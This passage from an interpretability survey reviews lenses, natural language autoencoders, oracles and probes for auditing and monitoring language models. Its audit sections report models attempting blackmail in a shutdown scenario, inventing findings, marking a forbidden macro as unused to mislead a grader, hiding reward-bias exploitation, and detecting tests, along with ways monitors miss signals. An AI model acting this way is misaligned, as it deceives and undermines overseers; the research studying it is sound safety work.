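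Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment and published their reviews. Nanda saw compelling evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate variables and that the J-space approximates this memory. Nanda was most persuaded by the swaps made in the middle of a computation, especially in the couplet, the ordered arithmetic, and a prompt where the model first decided whether to repeat or switch its last choice and then named an option. Nanda was less sure about the detailed properties of the J-space, which might not hold in other models.

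Working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda also repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, using a lens fitted to 25 texts. Nanda describes the core claims as replicated, but the individual results are mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item before the model names it | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
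| Intermediates in multilingual prompts and typos | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Word associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked high |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |
| Division into bands of layers | Similar, but less clean |

The two-hop result doesn't rule out the more mundane explanation for Qwen, and Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require an intermediate step. The rhyme and arithmetic results are a bigger problem, because those tasks supplied some of the most persuasive evidence in Claude. Nanda suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model might explain them. Until someone determines the reason, the strongest evidence for the workspace comes from models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

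Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise a different doubt in the same collection, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They accept that some representations are privileged, in that the model can report them and reason with them, but they are not convinced that these form a unified system. Representations useful for arithmetic and for creative writing might be accessible through separate mechanisms, and the lens would still pick out both, because both make certain words more likely. If so, success in monitoring one kind of reasoning would be weaker evidence that monitoring works for another.

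Later work has applied the method to other models with mixed results. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) finds a similar division by depth in nine models that process images as well as text. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the workspace scales with model size. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted words that the 7-billion-parameter Minerva represented but suppressed. The Jacobian lens found more of them than the logit lens at every depth, but never by much (25 against 21 at its best). The paper describes the Jacobian lens as more useful for reading than for intervening.

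*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a case where the advantage is much larger. While a model was describing a sport without naming it, the Jacobian lens assigned the sport a probability of 0.54 in a middle layer where the logit lens produced punctuation. In another model the paper compares, the looped Huginn-0125, the logit lens already produced the right word, so how much the correction helps evidently depends on the model.

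### Audits with the lens

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour. In one, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While the model was still reading the emails, the lens readings included "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then deleted the J-lens vectors for words that mark the scenario as artificial. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

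The deletion seems to have removed a belief that was restraining the model. But the same vectors also make the model say those words, and being unable to write "this is a test" could by itself change the model's reasoning. Nanda regards the experiment as confounded but expects some real effect, since the model had never attempted blackmail before the deletion.

The most useful case may be one where nobody knew what to look for. A simulated user gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them and reported invented findings instead. The readings at the fabricated text included "fake", "injection" and "prompt". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to sneak instructions to it in outside text. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation without the readings.

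Two further tests used models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 readings at the start of replies to unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model, or in the trained model when it was read with the logit lens. The other model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared when it began to answer harmless coding requests. Nanda found the first result impressive, but cautioned that such training can make its narrow subject show up even where it is irrelevant, which makes detection easier than in an ordinary model.

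False alarms are a problem when the lens is run at scale. Gurnee and colleagues combined its readings for "fictional" and "simulation" into a score for whether Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They compared this score with flags from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences and had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions. Given one flagged and one unflagged position, the score ranked the flagged one higher 85% of the time. The signal is clear, but a threshold that wrongly caught even 10% of the unflagged positions would raise more than 9,000 false alarms while catching at most 198 flagged positions.

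An AI agent did reasonably well at auditing Opus 4.6 with the Jacobian lens. The researchers gave it six transcripts and 18 claims to check about what had happened inside the model. On four transcripts, it matched or slightly beat an agent using the autoencoders. On a transcript about gaming a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 while the other agent scored 10, because the words it got from the lens, "reward" and "rejection", weren't precise enough to establish what the model had recognised. The comparison favours the autoencoders because they had supplied the correct answers.

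Nanda concludes that auditors should use the lens to generate hypotheses, then check them by other means. Gurnee and colleagues also decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

Training a model on what it would say about itself can change what the lens finds, which affects how far a monitor could rely on the lens. In one experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give an honest, principled reflection whenever somebody interrupted a task to ask for one. Nobody asked during the later tests, yet a dishonesty score for the model's reports on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the readings, and deleting such words raised the score to 0.22. The readings and the behaviour improved together in this case, but nobody has shown that they always change together.

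### Variables without a word

The lens has one direction per token, and many concepts are not tokens. Some gaps come only from how the vocabulary splits words. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". For these, Gurnee and colleagues devised a template lens. They had Claude write short passages that end just before a given word $w$, averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get $\mu_w$, and computed

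$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts calling for $w$ from the others.

With a vocabulary of about 12,700 words, the template lens recovered long words as reliably as short ones. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for a composer from Russian to German, while swapping only the first tokens of the names did not. Like the tuned lens, however, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the final answer. Another version trains a model to propose whole phrases. It explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations after rescaling, and on the blackmail emails it produced "personal leverage over him".

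A list of words also lacks grammar, so it doesn't show how each word is being used. "Fake" appeared in the blackmail test, where it apparently referred to the scenario, and in the prompt injection, where it referred to the search results. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in some software and was about to invent one. The model was suspicious in the first two cases and dishonest in the third, but a monitor that raised an alarm at "fake" would treat them alike. Butlin and his co-authors make the same point with the word "dog". English uses it both for a dog that does something and for a dog that something happens to, but a model may well represent the two differently.

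Other variables have no natural word. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 pass on a single number that indicates which of two names to ignore, and Llama stores sums as positions on circles. Something similar may explain why swapping number words never worked in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them inside it, in directions that don't match the number tokens.

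They also compared the features of a large sparse autoencoder with the J-space. Excluding features that merely trigger the next word, at most about 15% aligned with a few J-lens vectors. Most of the rest seemed to handle grammar and bookkeeping, such as a feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A safety monitor probably doesn't need those. It is more worrying that, in the early part of the workspace, MLPs amplified the best-aligned features more strongly than the J-lens vectors themselves, because the directions the model really uses may be close to those vectors but not the same.

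The concepts the lens can show also depend on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary contains single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". Nanda and colleagues noticed these phrases in the lens's readings of ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of verse without context. Steering against the phrases made the model less likely to recognise a pun. These preliminary results suggest that the phrases mark a step in which the model works out what kind of text it is reading. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies take the same step, but a lens built on single English tokens would not reveal it.

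All this makes an empty reading hard to interpret. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the lens to check whether a model that went along with a false statement internally represented it as false, and found no words related to falsity. This is some evidence that the model accepted the statement, but the reading would also be empty if the model represented the falsity in a form that doesn't correspond to any word.

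The link between intermediate concepts and words may also weaken as models change. Nanda's best guess is that these concepts lie near output directions because many later computations use them, and some of those computations produce the corresponding word. Nanda also hypothesizes that training needs a direction that many components can share, and the direction for producing the word is a natural choice. Either reason could apply less to models that reason at length in vectors without turning each step into text. Nanda warns that enough training of that kind could move their representations away from directions that correspond to human language.

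## Describing activations in sentences and auditing with the descriptions

The Jacobian lens can show that a word like "fake" is active, but not how the model is using it. A sentence describing the activations could show both. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method for training a model to write such sentences. By then they had used it to audit two of their models before release.

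### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the model they want to interpret. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in it.

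The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. It never receives the original model's input text. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

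Let $h$ be the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim V(h)}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2.$$

To grade an NLA, the researchers compare this loss with $B=\mathbb E_h\,\|h-\bar h\|^2$, the error one would make by always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. The share of that error which the NLA removes is its fraction of variance explained (FVE):

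$$\text{FVE}=\frac{B-\mathcal L}{B}.$$

Always guessing the average therefore scores 0, and a flawless copy scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They give snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask it to summarize the four or five features a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

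In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely. The reconstructor also keeps learning from the new descriptions. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

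The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, because the text enters the formula only through $R(z)$. If the verbalizer wrote "violin" for every activation about taxes and the reconstructor learned to decode it, the loss would be as low as for an accurate sentence. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for straying too far from the style learned during it keep the text in English, but neither rewards accuracy.

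Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information lies mostly in the text's meaning, not its exact wording.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

An edit to a description can also be converted into an edit to the model. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represents "rabbit" at the end of that line, before it starts the second. On Opus 4.6, the NLA's description at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits.

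The researchers rewrote that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z_{\text{original}}),\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The NLA for Opus may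 have been trained at the wrong layer.

The edited text contained "mouse", so the steering might only have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

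Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the steered state affects the choice but doubt that the state must be a belief about rewards. The added vector carries the content of the edit, and the model may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized.

### How much of the text is true

NLA descriptions regularly contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims that the Opus 4.6 NLA made about its input. About 64% of claims about general themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims in the descriptions,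 and distrust claims that appear only once.

The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models are less accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, split each description into separate claims and had a language model compare them with the source text. A second judge, which saw only the description, had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates:

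| Model the NLA reads | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Continuation picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An unsupported claim may still be true, since the judge saw only the text up to that point. Still, the two columns show that a description can be informative even when most of it is wrong. For example, one source text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description had "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The invented names share some spelling with the real one, which may be how they helped the reconstructor.

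Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs of their own and found that confabulation and bad writing increased as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly constant, so better reconstruction did not make the text more accurate in either study.

Other researchers tested how much the final text depends on Claude's guesses in the warm start. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B with Anthropic's code, on a fifth of the usual number of documents, and changed only the summaries. When they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every summary, the verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 of 780 steps. When they instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout the summary, it lasted hardly any longer. This is reassuring because it suggests that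 training removes content unrelated to the activation.

In the more revealing experiment, they told Claude to make every statement in the summaries false:

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

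The two NLAs were almost equally good at reconstruction, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims. This is partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the passage about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score therefore seems to come from information that an auditor could get by looking at the text. The experiments covered one small, dated model, and the Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate despite its lower FVE of 0.61.

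*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested which claims the reconstruction depends on by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. In Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5 7B, it got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test is insensitive, and a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test missed dependencies at the same rate, the true figure would still be under 10%. Paraphrasing left the reconstruction score intact, but masking the content words destroyed it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject of the text.

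Dingeto also found private codes in small NLAs trained on artificial stories whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction depended on false wording. For example, a verbalizer could write "copper" whenever the activation stood for wool. A paraphrase test wouldn't catch this, because every paraphrase of "copper" still means copper. Dingeto detected the codes with a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's output. Most of the false wording was useless to this reconstructor. Nobody has shown such codes in an NLA for a large model, but the paraphrase tests on the Claude NLAs don't rule them out.

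All these checks concern claims about the input text, whereas an auditor mostly wants to know what the model is doing with it. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't test claims about what the model is doing. Suppose a description lists words that an activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also includes the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to identify the activation, the claim about the model's purpose could be missing or wrong without affecting the score. They concede that such claims can be checked by intervening on the model, as in the rhyme experiment. But they point out that this is easiest for ordinary behaviour, and that for a hidden goal in a production model there is no known answer to compare with.

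### What an FVE of 0.7 leaves out

Variance measures how much something moves the vector, which can be very different from how much later layers depend on it. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that people can read 70% of what a layer passes on.

Suppose activations vary in three independent ways along perpendicular directions. The topic of the text accounts for 70% of the variance, its style for 29%, and whether the user's statement is true for 1%. A description that gives only the topic has an FVE of 0.70. Adding whether the statement is true raises the FVE to 0.71, while adding the style instead raises it to 0.99. If the model must now answer "true" or "false", its answer may depend entirely on whether the statement is true. Training does little to make the verbalizer include this information, because it adds only 0.01 to the FVE.

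Trained models contain small, important messages of this kind. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small pass information along single directions, and in Claude the small J-space part of a concept's direction was mostly responsible for the model naming the concept.

In an experiment on open models, researchers took a maths problem about how many cans of soup one can buy for a dollar and varied only the price per can. At the last token before the answer, they compared each NLA's reconstructions with a constant guess, the average activation over all the variants. The constant guess was closer to the actual activations for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The FVE within this set of problems was therefore below zero, even though these NLAs reach roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on general text.

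The two results are compatible. An FVE of 0.75 leaves an error equal to 25% of the total variance. If the variance among variants of one problem is only 5% of the total, and the error stays the same, the FVE among them is $1-0.25/0.05=-4$. A description with a negative score can still contain information about the price. Gemma's reconstructions differed between variants in the right direction, while Qwen's apparently did not.

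The same researchers looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning in the descriptions. They gave the models competition problems to answer immediately, without written working. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest. Just before those correct answers, the description singled out the answer in 42% of cases and contained something like a coherent chain of reasoning in 16%. Such a chain appeared before one of the 78 wrong answers.

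Even the coherent descriptions may be invented. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make up ten descriptions from the problem statement alone, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of them as with the real description. A verbalizer could therefore infer the problem and write a plausible solution that the model never followed. It is also possible that open models of this size do little reasoning in a single pass, in which case there was little to find.

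Lek and colleagues identified a further gap in the score. Since the reconstructor has to commit to one vector, the lowest average error it can reach for a description $z$ is

$$2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west with equal probability. A description that narrows it down to "east or west" is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, just like the average of all four. The description therefore earns no reward.

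Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy leaves east and north equally likely, the description "east or west" lets the reconstructor pick east. Its descriptions were about as useful as those of ordinary NLAs, and the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, from 84% to 72% for Qwen, and from 81% to 73% for a third model, Apertus.

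### What auditors found

Given all these errors, the best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where a description led to a discovery that researchers could confirm in another way.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian long before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different answer language, the descriptions referred to that language early on and almost never to other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

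In another case, the researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and a trace of the model's features confirmed this. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

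NLAs have also revealed reasoning that the model did not include in its text. Claude Mythos Preview, told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA descriptions referred to misleading a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions a similar use of NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, when researchers found the model apparently reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor its output.

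Anthropic's largest study of this kind examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the descriptions referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that the measure flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced any suspicion. It also flagged 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% of real conversations.

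The researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should, because no one can observe the model's beliefs directly. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the measure. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised it, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. The vector's effect is harder to explain by formatting, since the prompt stayed the same, but the vector may carry the general idea of a test without any belief about the present situation.

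The percentages also don't estimate how often the model thinks it is being tested. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, checking 50 per transcript would falsely flag about 5% of transcripts, and checking 500 would falsely flag about 39%. A monitor that samples positions can also miss a message that appears at only a few of them. On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than the model expressed in its own text, because the 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage where the model expressed its suspicion. Descriptions of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention the suspicion either.

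Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with other tools by having an AI auditor investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. The model's training data included an invented study of 52 biases in the systems that grade language models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases. It did so 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA but no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% without an NLA, even when it had a sparse autoencoder.

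The NLA's training data didn't include the invented study, but its initial weights came from the dishonest model and so contained some information about the study. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of activations across the reply and found references to known biases. Success depended on which layer the NLA described. An NLA just before the middle of the model revealed the motive, while NLAs two thirds of the way through revealed individual biases but not what connected them. An NLA also raised the success rate of auditors that could search all of the model's training data. When auditors could search only the pretraining documents, which included the invented study, they did well with search alone and the NLA didn't improve their success rate.

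### Predicting what a model would do

Deliberately planted motives may be unusually easy to find, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour that arose by itself in ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers because of the names of the function's two inputs. It gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

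The researchers ran thousands of such experiments and turned them into a test. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers changed the agent, the settings and the instructions.

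The agents did use what they read. It sometimes helped them, but about as often it omitted the relevant fact or misled them. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that really mattered. A monitor might still be useful if it only detected a dangerous topic, but an auditor trying to learn why a model did something needs descriptions that state the cause.

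Bazzani and Mossing got better results with a different kind of question. They took essays, blog posts and extracts from old books and asked Qwen3 8B for the author's native language or age, or the period of the book. Qwen answered more accurately when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the activations evidently contained knowledge that it didn't use when answering from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, read only the text and did much better than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions, so an auditor with a good model may not need the NLA for such questions.

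They also tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but scores on this one hardly improved afterwards, and none of their changes to the NLA helped much. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. On two other tests, one about methods for solving maths problems and one about the period of a book, scores fell with further training even as reconstruction improved. One would expect this if the verbalizer drops details that matter to an auditor in favour of details that account for more variance.

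Several changes improved the verbalizer on most tests. Bazzani and Mossing gave it activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. They also briefly rewarded it for true claims about the text at the end of training. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly because it became vague.

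### Asking questions of an activation

An NLA's description contains whatever helps reconstruct the activation, which may not include what the auditor wants to know. With an activation oracle, the auditor can ask a specific question about the activation, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about hidden instructions, simple classification tasks, and predicting the words around an activation. Training the oracle for Qwen3 8B took only ten GPU-hours.

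A drawback of asking an oracle questions is that the question suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks its user is Russian can guess "yes", so an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted provides stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed to cancel out a preference for one position.

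*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could hardly predict which of two answers a model was about to give, scoring 0.55 where guessing scores 0.5. When asked for the result of a sum, it made up numbers. It did better at predicting neighbouring words in a model's reasoning, scoring 0.38 for the next word and 0.45 for the previous one. A language model given the same text scored 0.30 and 0.20, so some of the oracle's information does seem to come from the activations.

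An oracle's correct answer can still mislead, because the oracle may reconstruct the text from the activation and answer from the text, as any reader could. In the maths experiments, an oracle for Qwen3 8B wrote fluent reasoning that ended in the right answer just as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong. The oracle was apparently solving the problem itself instead of reporting how Qwen had tried to solve it.

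One remedy is to let the oracle read several layers together. A researcher trained such oracles for Qwen3 4B and tested them on seven unfamiliar classification tasks. Average accuracy rose from 65% with one layer to about 72% with three and up to 76% with six. The gains were largest for identifying the language of a text and telling singular from plural, which earlier layers may represent more clearly. These results are a reason for the monitoring proposal to record more than one boundary. The oracles were still erratic. Putting "Hi" before a question about harmful information could change the answer from "yes" to "no". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also proposes reading several layers and positions, along with better training conversations and text the model itself has written.

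### Probes as running monitors

NLAs take too much compute to run all the time. The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the compute needed. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped detect when a model had made up a record or a citation, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage, but it made a secret word harder to find, because that signal was concentrated at one token.

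A linear probe needs only one dot product per activation, so it can run on every token while the model writes. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to track whether a model already had its final answer while it was still writing out its reasoning. Stopping the model once it had the answer saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. The same probe would show a human reader that the rest of the written reasoning had no influence on the answer.

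In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a probe for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) scored 0.77. This is probably too high, because the researchers tested the probe on its training data. Someone has to choose a probe's target in advance, so auditors could use an NLA on a few transcripts to discover what to look for, then train a probe to detect it everywhere.

Probes also go out of date when developers continue to train the model. Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in small models. The information was still in the activations, but its format had changed. A linear map with a constant, fitted without new labels to pairs of old and new activations on the same texts, restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. A monitor therefore needs translations between versions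 of a model as well as between layers, and an operator would have to refit them after every update. Dingeto also proposes training the model to keep chosen content readable by a probe.

### Describing what a stack of layers does

NLAs, oracles and probes all read a message at one or more boundaries. In August 2026, Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, tried to describe what happens between two boundaries. The method, called a natural language transcoder, works like an NLA except that the verbalizer receives the difference between the residual stream after a stack of layers and the stream before it,

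$$\Delta h=h_{\text{out}}-h_{\text{in}},$$

and the reconstructor has to rebuild this difference from the text. The difference is exactly the sum of what the layers in the stack wrote.

The first experiment used all 24 layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, as the "stack". For the warm start, a teacher model received the text, the logit lens readings before and after the stack, and the tokens whose scores had risen or fallen most. It described in two or three points what the layers had strengthened, suppressed or resolved. The FVE was 0.119 after the warm start and 0.503 after reinforcement learning. When Hao replaced the real difference with the reconstructed one, the model's top prediction stayed the same in only 29.5% of cases.

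Hao then checked by hand whether each of 100 descriptions predicted a plausible continuation in context and whether it named the right tokens as promoted or suppressed. Forty-eight descriptions met the first criterion and 48 met the second, but only 20 met both. If the criteria were unrelated, about 23 would be expected to meet both, so a description that met one was no more likely to meet the other. The descriptions were best where few continuations were possible, as with "of" after "ranks". They often gave the right kind of continuation, such as a date, but got the specific one wrong.

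A larger verbalizer may do better, and Hao plans to try one with 7 billion parameters. But part of the difficulty is that the verbalizer receives only what the layers added, not what they started from, and different texts or calculations can lead to similar additions. For example, a network that retrieves "Austin" directly and one that first computes "Texas" might add nearly the same vector over the whole stack, so even a perfect description of that vector would not distinguish them.

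## What happens inside the boxes

Two networks can compute nearly the same message in different ways, and the only way to tell them apart is to follow the calculation inside the boxes. Monitoring messages is appealing because nobody has to do this for every box. Still, examining a few boxes is a good way to check whether they are sensible units and how much each can do unobserved. Researchers do this either by training a more readable substitute for part of the model or by splitting the model's own weights into smaller pieces.

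### Imitating an MLP

Sparse autoencoders on both sides of an MLP show which features go in and which come out, but not how the first produce the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes this point about all methods that only describe activations. Each feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a result from one sentence may not hold for others. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature in one sentence, English surnames might also activate it in other sentences, or Polish ones might fail to.

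Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this by training a wider MLP, called a transcoder, in which few neurons are active at a time. For an input $x$ to the original MLP, it computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(Ex+b),\qquad T(x)=Dz+c,$$

and training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-T(x)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each transcoder feature $i$ has a direction $e_i$ along which it reads (a row of $E$) and a direction $d_i$ along which it writes (a column of $D$). At any one token, its direct contribution to a feature $j$ in a later layer is

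$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

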